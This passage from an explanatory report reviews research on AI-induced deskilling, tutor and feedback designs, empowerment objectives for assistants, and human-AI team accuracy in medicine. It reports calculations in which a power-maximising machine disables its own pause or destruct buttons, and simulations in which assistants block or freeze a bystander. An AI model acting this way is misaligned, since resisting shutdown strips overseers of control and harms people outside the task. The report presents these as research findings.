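Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, gives the results relative to the control group. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the guided tutor. In the exam, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower, while those who had used the tutor did not differ significantly from the control group. If the control group had averaged 30 points out of 100 each time, the scores would have looked like this:

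| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 30 | 30 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 44 | 25 |
| Guided tutor | 68 | About 30 |

The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but students were no better at mathematics afterwards than those who had used a textbook. A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that the textbook was the worst way to learn. On this evidence, guided help prevents harm but doesn't add skill. Tsipursky warns against applying the 17% figure to education in general, since the study covered particular topics and one generation of AI.

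Another way to limit how much AI help people use is to charge for it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order using five clues. Everyone solved puzzles without AI at the beginning and end. In a 20-minute round in between, two of the three groups could ask an AI, which was always right, for the position of one randomly chosen object. A solved puzzle earned 15 cents, and each request cost 1.5 cents in one group and 2.7 cents in the other.

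People asked for help an average of 6.67 times when it was cheap and 3.33 times when it was expensive. The gap is large, but chance could explain it because the number of requests varied so much between people. The table shows the results of the last round, when nobody had AI.

| Group | Gain since the first round, in correct objects per minute | Average time per puzzle in the last round |
|---|---|---|
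| No AI | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive help | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap help | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

The differences in the middle column are also weak evidence. The difference in time is stronger evidence. People who had had easy access to help took significantly longer than either of the other groups, so they had become slower than they might have been, but they were about as accurate.

Wu and colleagues then looked at how people had used the AI. They calculated each person's "solo share", the fraction of solving time spent working before asking for help, and fitted this model:

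change in ability = a + b × starting ability + c × solo share

The estimate of c was 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246, so people who worked alone for longer tended to improve more. One extra minute of solo work in the 20-minute round was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. When Wu and colleagues replaced solo share with the number of requests, they found no association. This suggests that how long people think before asking for help may matter more than how often they ask. But people chose how long to think, and those who persisted might have learned more anyway.

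The lupus software could start with a small hint, such as a note that the clinician hasn't opened the kidney results. If that wasn't enough, it could list several diseases to consider, and name the likeliest only as a last resort. Neither of these studies shows how well this would work when the AI is sometimes wrong. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but by less than complete solutions did, perhaps because part of an argument is harder to check than the whole.

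### Showing people how they rely on the AI

Withholding answers also has drawbacks. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which withholding them demotivated weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system. Other learners may switch to a chatbot that gives them the answer. Maier and colleagues therefore left full answers available and tested whether people would ask for fewer of them if they could see how they were using the system.

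In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems, then took a six-question test without AI. All but a control group had an assistant during practice that explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only if explicitly asked. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem.

Some participants also received what Maier and colleagues call metacognitive feedback. After each problem, a language model wrote a short note on how the person had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding on the next problems. A chart showed who had done the work, on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The feedback didn't tell people how much help to ask for.

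A second design rewarded a correct answer with 10 points if the person had used no AI or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value. One group had both the feedback and the rewards.

| Group | Problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Test questions right without AI |
|---|---|---|
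| No AI | | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with rewards | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Access to the AI did not by itself significantly lower test scores. This differs from the Turkish trial, perhaps because people in this study had to ask explicitly for a complete answer and most never did.

Maier and colleagues compared the two groups that received feedback with the two AI groups that didn't. Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of getting a test question right by about half (odds ratio 1.51). The groups with feedback got about 65% of the test right, compared with about 60% for those without it, a difference of a third of a question.

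The evidence for both effects is borderline. Maier and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and used one-sided tests, which count only a result in the predicted direction, and both results were significant (p = 0.026 and p = 0.030). The two-sided 95% intervals for the odds ratios run from 0.22 to 1.00 for asking and from 0.98 to 2.33 for the test. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so by this stricter standard the experiment may not quite rule that out.

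The rewards had no significant effect on either outcome. They made people less likely to use the assistant at all, perhaps even for the guidance that might have taught them something. People given rewards also reported more mental effort than people given feedback.

The feedback seems to have worked by making people less likely to keep asking for complete answers. It barely changed how many people asked for one at least once (38% with feedback alone, compared with 39% with plain AI). But people who had asked for one complete answer asked for the next one too 56% of the time with feedback, compared with 70% without it.

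Maier and colleagues found no sign that the feedback, despite its name, made people better judges of their own ability. Participants who received it were no better at predicting their test scores, and their confidence was no better a guide to which of their answers were right. This matters for the clinician, who needs a sense of when to doubt as well as more practice. The experiment also can't show which part of the feedback produced the gain, or whether the gain lasted, because the test came immediately after practice.

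Maier and colleagues found no sign that the feedback helped some people more than others, whereas the forcing designs had helped people more if they were motivated to think hard. But people with less confidence in their ability asked for complete answers more often, so those who most needed practice got less of it.

A version for the clinic could run once a week instead of after every patient. It might tell the clinician that they opened the software's suggestion before entering a diagnosis for 18 of their last 20 patients with joint pain, and offer a few past cases to diagnose without it. This feedback should probably go only to the clinician. If managers could see it, they might treat reliance on the software as a disciplinary matter, much as the authorities treat disagreement with NarxCare, and clinicians would have a reason to enter a token diagnosis to improve their figures.

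### Giving the person a task of their own

In all these designs, the clinician and the software work on the same question. Buijsman and colleagues would prefer them to work on different questions where possible. They argue that people whose main job is to correct a machine get little practice, like Bainbridge's plant operators, and struggle to stay attentive when errors are rare.

Buijsman and colleagues use driving as one example. The more drivers trust a self-driving car, the longer they take to react when they have to step in. Other cars leave the driving to the person and give advice through touch, by changing the pressure in the accelerator pedal and nudging the steering wheel towards the course the computer has calculated. Buijsman and colleagues report that these aids don't slow drivers' reactions.

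Their other example is a study of management consultants, who solved problems 23% worse when a language model drafted their report than when they wrote it themselves. Tsipursky describes what is probably the same experiment, with 758 participants. On 18 tasks within the AI's abilities, people with AI worked faster and produced better answers. The drop came on a single problem, which the researchers chose because the AI would handle it badly. So the study shows that people often fail to correct a wrong draft, but it didn't test whether consultants with a separate task would have done better, or how well they could work without AI afterwards.

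The driving example doesn't quite fit "independent tasks" either, since the driver and the computer are both steering the same car. Doing the task instead of watching it seems to be what protects the driver. For the lupus software, that principle is more useful than dividing the work into independent tasks, because nobody can split the question of whether a patient has lupus into two unrelated jobs.

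A clinic could apply it in two ways. The software could take over other work, such as finding old test results and checking whether a new drug is safe with the patient's other medicines, and leave diagnosis to the clinician. Or the clinician and the software could each diagnose every patient independently, with a referral if either diagnosis suggests lupus. Hospitals have tried a similar arrangement in breast screening, where the radiologist reads scans as before and so keeps up the skill.

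The second arrangement catches more cases but also leads to more needless referrals. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have lupus. The clinician alone would catch 70% of them and the software 80%, and each would wrongly refer 5% of the other patients. If their errors are unrelated, together they would catch 47 of the 50 instead of the clinician's 35, but needless referrals would rise from about 48 to 93. In practice, some patients are hard for both to diagnose, so their errors would overlap and the clinic would catch fewer than 47.

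Buijsman and colleagues accept that separate roles aren't always possible. For example, a language model that helps with programming has to work on the same code as the programmer. For such cases, they recommend regular practice without the AI.

### Practising without the system

Aviation is the usual model for keeping decision-makers practised. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says in AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?* that airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months. He suggests that AI tools sometimes test or coach their users.

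Doctors in London and safety experts at Lufthansa have proposed a fuller version for medicine. According to Ophthalmology Times' *Using medical AI as ‘autopilot’ risks deskilling of clinicians* (2026), they recommend that hospitals:

- measure how well clinicians perform without AI, and require a minimum amount of unaided practice
- teach junior doctors to reason independently before giving them AI
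- run compulsory simulations in which the AI fails
- switch the AI off without warning now and then, to see whether clinicians can manage

These are proposals, and the steps hospitals are known to be taking in 2026 are more modest. The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York requires staff to be able to do a task themselves before they use an AI tool for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees (Dyrda, 2026, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*). Some medical teachers have students solve problems with their laptops closed, or ask them to find the mistakes in an AI's answer. In written guidance, Youngjin Cho of the University of Georgia School of Medicine tells students to use their brain before they check AI.

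The Brooklyn rule would stop a junior doctor from using the lupus software before learning to recognise lupus. But a doctor who meets that requirement could lose the skill within a year. The aviation model addresses this with repeated testing. It is unknown whether this would work for AI, since Buijsman and colleagues say they know of no empirical results on training designed for it.

Unaided practice on real patients also raises an ethical problem. Suppose clinicians diagnose 78% of patients correctly alone and 85% with the software. A clinician who sees 30 patients on a day without it would misdiagnose about two more than usual. Those patients would be harmed so that the clinician could practise, and nobody would have asked for their consent. Over time, other patients might benefit if the practice helped the clinician catch the software's mistakes, but a hospital should want evidence of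 that before it accepts the harm.

Simulated cases avoid the problem. They can also include planted errors, and clinicians can find out immediately whether they were right, which rarely happens in a real clinic. The update design avoids the problem too, because the clinician makes a full diagnosis and the patient still benefits from the software a moment later. That makes it the most attractive design here for everyday use, but it won't prepare clinicians to work without a second opinion, so hospitals would still need simulations for that.

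### Which skills are worth keeping

This practice takes time, and people can't keep every skill that a machine could take over. Wachter says he can no longer read a map and doesn't mind. Buijsman and colleagues are similarly relaxed about the loss of mental arithmetic.

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, argues for letting go of a much more serious skill, open abdominal surgery. He used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix a problem if something went wrong, Tanner (2026) reports in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*. But 15 or 20 years later, he says, the technology had improved so much that surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery.

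This is one surgeon's recollection, and "many" complications doesn't mean all of them. It also leaves out the patients who had complications during the 15 or 20 years before the technology improved. A skill can be worth keeping until technology makes it unnecessary.

| Skill | Why people might let it go | Why they might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | Calculators are very reliable, and serious failures are easy to spot | Learning it gives people a feel for numbers |
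| Writing code by hand | A programmer may produce better code with AI | It teaches people how programs work, so they can judge and repair them |
| Opening the abdomen | Surgeons can handle many complications without it | A surgeon who does need it has no time to learn |
| Judging whether a patient's findings fit lupus | Software might do it more accurately on average | It is how the clinician notices that the software is wrong |

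Buijsman and colleagues argue that people should still learn arithmetic and coding even if machines later do most of the work. They also argue that the calculator is a misleading comparison for AI, because people can safely forget long division only when calculators hardly ever get it wrong. Diagnostic software does make errors, and a clinician who forgets what lupus looks like can no longer catch them.

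Who needs the skill also matters. A hospital might manage with a few surgeons who can open an abdomen, provided one is always close by. But every clinician needs to be able to notice a wrong diagnosis, because no one will call a specialist until the clinician in the room suspects a problem. So it seems reasonable to leave rare procedures to a few experts and spend most practice time on the judgements that every user of the software has to make.

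However, this argument holds only if practised clinicians catch the software's mistakes. If they mostly overrode correct suggestions, as most of the bail judges did, keeping up the skill would be expensive and would not protect patients. A hospital could test this by planting errors in simulated cases and comparing clinicians who had kept in practice with those who hadn't.

Where a skill matters mainly to the person who has it, that person should decide whether to rely on AI for it. Someone who wants a working website may be glad never to learn to code, while a student who asks for the same code may regret being given it. A sensible standard is whether people would approve of their reliance on AI if they thought about it. But they can only judge this if they know what they are losing, and Maier and colleagues note that the Turkish students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot didn't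 realise that it had hurt their exam performance. They could at least have found out from an occasional test without the AI.

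## Empowerment as a quantity that a machine can maximise

The designers of forcing functions, guided tutors and feedback charts each chose which part of the work to leave to the person. Some AI researchers have tried a more general approach, in which they define a person's power as a number and train a machine to act in ways that raise it.

### Influence measured in bits

The best-known measure of empowerment is based on the idea that, other things being equal, it is better to be prepared and have options. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Counting the actions open to someone is a poor measure of their options, because several actions may lead to the same result and one action may lead to different results on different days.

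In an earlier paper also called *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) dealt with both problems by treating an action as a kind of message. An agent (a person, an animal or a machine) sends the message by acting and receives it by sensing what happens afterwards. The more reliably the result shows which action the agent took, the more influence the agent has.

Mutual information measures this as the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the uncertainty removed by answering a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely.

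mutual information: I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the action and S is what the agent senses later. H(S) is the uncertainty about S beforehand, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference between the two depends on how often the agent takes each action, so Klyubin and colleagues used the highest value that any pattern of choices could produce. Information theorists call this the channel capacity.

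formal empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing A

(Klyubin and colleagues just call it "empowerment". The word "formal" keeps it apart from the ordinary meaning.)

Suppose the clinician's screen has four buttons, and each reliably books the patient with a different specialist. The clinician can choose among four certain outcomes, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If a fault makes all four buttons book the same specialist, empowerment falls to 0 bits.

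Only influence that the agent can perceive counts towards its empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a neurosurgeon might see you make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the effect, you will never know you have that control. By the same logic, a clinician who refers patients and never hears what became of them has no formal empowerment over their recovery, however much the referrals helped.

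Information alone can raise empowerment, which makes the measure relevant to decision support. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have lupus or another disease, and each disease has one treatment that works. If the clinician can't tell which disease it is, either treatment has a 50% chance of working, so the choice between them has 0 bits of influence over recovery. A clinician who knows the disease has 1 bit of influence. A clinician whose only information is a suggestion from software that is right 90% of the time has about 0.53 bits.

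The clinician has the full bit of empowerment only because they could also pick the wrong treatment and leave the patient ill. If the software gave every patient the right treatment automatically, the patients would do just as well, but the clinician would have 0 bits.

Some evidence suggests that people notice what the formula measures. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies of a control task in which people associated low formal empowerment with frustration and performed better when it was high.

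### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant can maximise a person's formal empowerment instead of its own. The usual alternative is to infer what the person wants and help them get it, which works badly when the inference is wrong. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes programmers who accept a large block of suggested code and then have to fix the part that rests on a wrong assumption. The assistant could ask first, but questions interrupt people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) adds that people's goals change and that their behaviour may not reveal them. For example, a clinician who orders an antibody test may suspect lupus, or may only want to reassure the patient.

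An assistant that maximises a person's options doesn't need to know the person's goal. If someone is in a room with several locked doors, it can unlock them all without finding out which one the person wants to use. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues built assistants on this principle in *AvE* (2020), estimating a person's empowerment by simulating random sequences of actions. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues introduced a variant called effective empowerment, which is easier to learn from data. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a person's actual behaviour produces, rather than the maximum that any behaviour could produce. Ellis and colleagues note that this earlier work mostly used simple grids and video games.

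Maximising options can work against a person who wants to close some of them. Salge and colleagues warn that a program which maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal that leaves few options. Someone trying to submit a job application might get little help, because submitting a draft rules out the other applications it could have become.

Another problem with effective empowerment is that it falls when a person has already decided what to do. A clinician who refers every patient with a particular rash has no effective empowerment over those referrals, because an action that was certain in advance provides no information. This is true even if the clinician has excellent reasons for the referrals and is free to do otherwise.

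### The Empower algorithm

Ellis and colleagues turned this link between predictability and influence into a training method. The assistant should write a programmer's next few words of code when they are easy to predict and stop when they are hard to predict, because the programmer then probably has a decision to make.

The mathematical argument is that a choice can't carry more information about the future than there was uncertainty about the choice:

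I(next token; future text) ≤ H(next token)

A token is a word or part of a word. If the next token is almost certain, writing it gives the programmer almost no effective empowerment. The algorithm, called Empower, uses a language model to estimate that certainty:

1. Take a program and cut it off at a random point.
2. Have the language model estimate the probability of each token that came next, without showing it the problem the program was meant to solve.
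3. Multiply these probabilities together in order, and keep the longest run of tokens whose product stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that run and then hand back.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Token | Probability | Product so far | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Second | 0.95 | 0.86 | Yes |
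| Third | 0.9 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 0.23 | No |

The assistant learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The number of tokens the programmer gets depends heavily on the threshold. Ellis and colleagues write it as 2^−η, with η = 0.32 in their simulations and η = 4 in their study of real programmers, which gives thresholds of about 0.80 and 0.06. In this example, the simulated programmer would get two tokens and the real programmers would get all four, including the one that looked most like a decision.

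Predictability is also an imperfect guide to importance. A variable's name is hard to predict and recurs throughout the code, so choosing it counts as influential, but the program does the same thing whatever the name. The opposite error, treating a choice as unimportant because it is predictable, would be more serious in the clinic. If the record makes it nearly certain that the clinician will write "lupus", an assistant trained this way would write it for them. It would take over the ordinary diagnoses that keep clinicians' skills in practice. If clinicians predictably made the same mistake, it would learn to fill that in too.

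### What people and simulations showed

For the human study, 18 people worked on one of two small Python problems, such as simulating a player who walks across a grid with lava. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. Both assistants used the same small language model. One had the Empower training, while the other had no special training and a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion.

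| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015), though with 18 people its size is uncertain. Ellis and colleagues attribute it to the training, which made the assistant stop when its prediction of what the user would type was uncertain. But Empower made 38% fewer suggestions and showed people about a third as much text, so participants may simply have preferred fewer and shorter suggestions. When asked which assistant's suggestions were more relevant, 61% chose Empower, which could easily be due to chance.

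In the simulations, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then add a little code. Ellis and colleagues tried three models as the assistant.

| Assistant model | Problems solved with Empower | With the best alternative version of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
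| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

These are large gains, although the 192% that the paper's abstract reports as an average gain over one alternative is about the size of the largest single gain in its detailed results. The comparisons did not include the simulated programmer working alone, so they show that Empower was a better assistant than the others but do not show how much it helped.

Neither test measured skill. The real programmers worked unassisted only at the start, and nobody retested them afterwards. The simulated programmer was a fixed model with no skill to gain or lose. The preference result can't substitute for a measure of skill, because Sharma and colleagues warn about optimising for short-term satisfaction.

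One of the scores that Ellis and colleagues used even treats practice as a cost. It gives a correct program fewer points the more the programmer had to read and write:

score for a correct program = 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

Someone who read 200 suggested tokens and wrote 100 would score 0.93, while someone who wrote all 300 unaided would score 0.86. Scoring the first person higher is reasonable if a programmer only wants the program, but not if they are also trying to keep the ability to write it.

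### Counting goals instead of results

Formal empowerment can also be high when a person can't reach any of their goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove this with an example of a person with four possible goals and three moves. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven useless switches. The person has eight choices at each move (one of the seven switches, or none), so they can produce 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different sequences of events, or 9 bits. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal, which allows only 13 different sequences, or 3.70 bits, so an assistant that maximised formal empowerment would block the goals and leave the switches working.

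Heitzig and Potham measure power by goals instead, in the spirit of the capability approach. For each goal that a person might have, they estimate C, the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. Individual power combines these estimates:

individual power = log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all possible goals)

The exponent ζ (zeta) has to be greater than 1, so that goals a person can reach reliably count for more than goals they are unlikely to reach. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, partly for symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k results at will has log₂ k bits of power. If the result is purely random, with each of the k results equally likely, an exponent of 2 gives −log₂ k bits. Complete power and complete powerlessness are then equally far from zero.

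Suppose a person has three possible goals, one of which they have already met. Ignoring the discount for delay:

| The other two goals | Calculation with exponent 2 | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Certain if the person tries | log₂ (1 + 1 + 1) | 1.58 bits |
| Probability of one half each | log₂ (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) | 0.58 bits |
| Out of reach | log₂ (1 + 0 + 0) | 0 bits |

C depends on how the person would actually behave, including their mistakes, so adding options can reduce individual power. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a machine decides how many options to offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. Suppose the person is about 7.4 times as likely to choose the option they want as any one of the others, and has not yet met any goal.

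| Options offered | Chance of getting the one they want | Formal empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.00 bits | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 4.32 bits | 0.65 bits |

Formal empowerment keeps rising as the list gets longer, but individual power peaks at six items. This is a reason for a diagnostic tool to narrow the possibilities to a few instead of listing every disease that fits.

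Heitzig and Potham calculate that if a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and delays do little harm, a machine that allows for mistakes would ask for confirmation once before obeying. A machine that maximised formal empowerment would have no reason to ask.

Their calculations about switching the machine off are less reassuring. In most of the cases they consider, a machine that can disable its own buttons would leave a pause button working but disable a button that destroys it. It would also disable the pause button if the person was likely enough to press it, or lost enough power during a pause. In one version, a pause cuts the person's power from 100 bits to 90, and the machine leaves the button working only if the person has less than about a 1 in 11 chance of pressing it at each opportunity. People could therefore lose the ability to stop a system because they had come to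 depend on it. That would defeat one of the main purposes of control, so designers would have to protect the stop button separately.

### One person's power and everyone else's

A decision support system affects more people than its user. Heitzig and Potham therefore add up power in a way that favours whoever has least:

total power = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξ × individual power) over all people)

A larger ξ (xi) gives more weight to the least powerful people. Even with ξ = 1, a clinician's gains can't make up for a patient's loss of their last choice. For example, if each has 1 bit of power, the total is 0. If the clinician's power then rises to 10 bits and the patient's falls to 0, the total drops slightly below 0, even though the clinician gained 9 bits and the patient lost only 1.

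In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how an assistant built to help only its user affects a bystander. They generated 400 small grids at random, each with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant that could move boxes out of the way. Some assistants maximised the user's effective empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped with that. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

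| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% of grids | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. Another never moved the box that trapped the bystander in a corner, because the user had no need to go there. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistants with an inferred goal froze the bystander so often because its movements interfered with that goal. The other assistants had less reason to freeze it, since the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would wander about.

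The paper counts any drop in empowerment towards these percentages, however small, so random variation alone could put many grids in the table. The baseline is also an assistant that acts at random, rather than no assistant. In the last row, the random assistant would presumably freeze the bystander now and then, which makes it an easy baseline to beat and may partly explain the 27%. The 96% is harder to discount, because those assistants left the bystander worse off than one that froze people at random.

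Real assistants could cause similar harm wherever people share something scarce. Yang and colleagues imagine one that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager. The lupus software could similarly book every specialist appointment early for one clinician's patients, leaving none for a colleague's.

An obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment too. In a separate set of 110 grids, Yang and colleagues found 106 in which maximising the user's empowerment had reduced the bystander's. When the assistant maximised the sum of the two, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those grids and didn't change significantly in the rest. But users reached their own goals less often. Somebody still has to decide how much each person's empowerment should count, because neither formula provides a basis for that choice.

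### What the numbers leave out

People can have influence they don't know about. *Active Inference* (2026) defines objective empowerment as the control an agent could have in principle, and subjective empowerment as the control it believes it has. The 737 MAX pilots, who didn't know how to override MCAS, had less subjective than objective empowerment. Maximising subjective empowerment wouldn't be a safe remedy, because a system could do so by making people overconfident. The formulas also don't distinguish understanding from good advice. The clinician with 90% accurate software had 0.53 bits of influence over the patient's recovery, and would have had the same amount if they had been right 90% of the time through their own understanding of lupus.

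That equality disappears when the software fails, which gives designers a way to bring skill into the calculation. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the machine assume some chance that it will stop working. It should then avoid plans that leave people dependent on it. They suspect that a machine with their objective would also teach people useful skills, but they haven't tested this. The approach would work only if the machine could predict how much skill people lose by relying on it, and researchers have struggled to measure such losses even in colonoscopy.

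Heitzig and Potham's formula treats all possible goals alike, whether or not anyone holds them. One advantage over maximising satisfaction is that a machine gains nothing by persuading people to want less. But someone has to write the list of goals, which requires judgments about values, and the way they divide up the goals affects the result, as Heitzig and Potham acknowledge. Suppose a hospital listed referral to each of twelve specialists as a separate goal, but the patient's informed choice of treatment as only one. The machine would mostly protect the clinician's choice of specialist.

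More options aren't always better, even for people who never make mistakes. A patient may prefer to leave a frightening choice to the doctor, and a hospital limits painkiller doses to remove an option. Heitzig and Potham's approach can justify the dose limit, because an overdose would destroy the patient's power later on, but it can't easily represent the patient's wish not to choose.

These measures may turn out to be more useful for monitoring systems than for training them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the quantities they study is a safe objective by itself, but they show how to use records of real use to check whether outcomes still reflect what people wanted. The check compares p, how often people get what they were trying for, with q, how often they would get it by chance:

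bits of information about people's goals ≥ p log₂ (p/q) + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose patients choose among four treatment aims, and each outcome satisfies exactly one, so q is 25%. If 90% of patients get the outcome they wanted (p = 90%), the outcomes carry at least 1.37 bits of information about their aims, out of a possible 2. If software steers everyone the same way whatever they want, p falls to 25% and the minimum falls to 0. But if patients never got what they wanted, the minimum would be 0.42 bits, because each outcome would rule out one aim. A hospital would therefore have to check p as well as the number of bits, and it could calculate p only if patients recorded their aims before the software made its suggestion.

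## When the machine decides better alone

Every design described so far keeps a person in the decision. If the lupus software would diagnose more patients correctly without the clinician, keeping the clinician in charge harms patients. If the software were 90% accurate alone and 85% accurate with the clinician, a clinic that sees 30 patients a day would misdiagnose about 1.5 more patients a day by keeping the clinician in charge.

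The objection has three premises:

1. On some tasks, an AI deciding alone makes fewer mistakes than a person deciding with its help.
2. Those mistakes cost lives, health or money.
3. Nothing that people gain by keeping a person in charge is worth that cost.

If all three hold for a task, the AI should do it alone.

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, argues that AI alone is likely to beat doctors, whether or not they use AI, at mental work such as diagnosis, choosing tests and managing chronic disease. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI to be ready for some of this work by 2030. Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in the answer.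 Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them (Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026)). He may be right about what patients want, but their preferences aren't evidence of whether doctors or language models make fewer mistakes.

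### What the comparisons have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The differences below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| People with AI, compared with | Average difference |
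|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever did better alone, people or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, on decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, on creative tasks | +0.19 (not significant) |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gap between decision tasks and creative tasks was significant, although only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with a person supplying the idea for a picture and the AI filling in routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice. The clinician and the lupus software work in the same way.

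Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies, and got a similar result. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included AI working alone, so the second figure is much less certain. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

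The 2026 analysis found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations, but the 2024 analysis did not. The larger gains may simply have come from people agreeing more often with a stronger AI, as in the early experiments on explanations.

Recent comparisons in medicine mostly follow the same pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors reasoned through written cases with or without GPT-4. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic problems with a system that compared their diagnosis with its own. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors on questions about skin disease. *RareLens* (2026) counted how often doctors and AI handled a rare-disease case successfully from start to finish.

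| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning through written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnostic problems | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Questions about skin disease | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Rare diseases, start to finish | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

(The 87.5% follows from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report.)

AI alone has the highest score in every row, but its lead over the pairs in the diagnostic problems could be due to chance. In that trial, clinicians who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's averaged 82%, compared with 85% for those who saw the AI's opinion first, and the difference was not significant. By contrast, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, reviewed 52 clinical studies and found more benefit when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together. Making clinicians think first may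 therefore reduce accuracy, though probably not by much.

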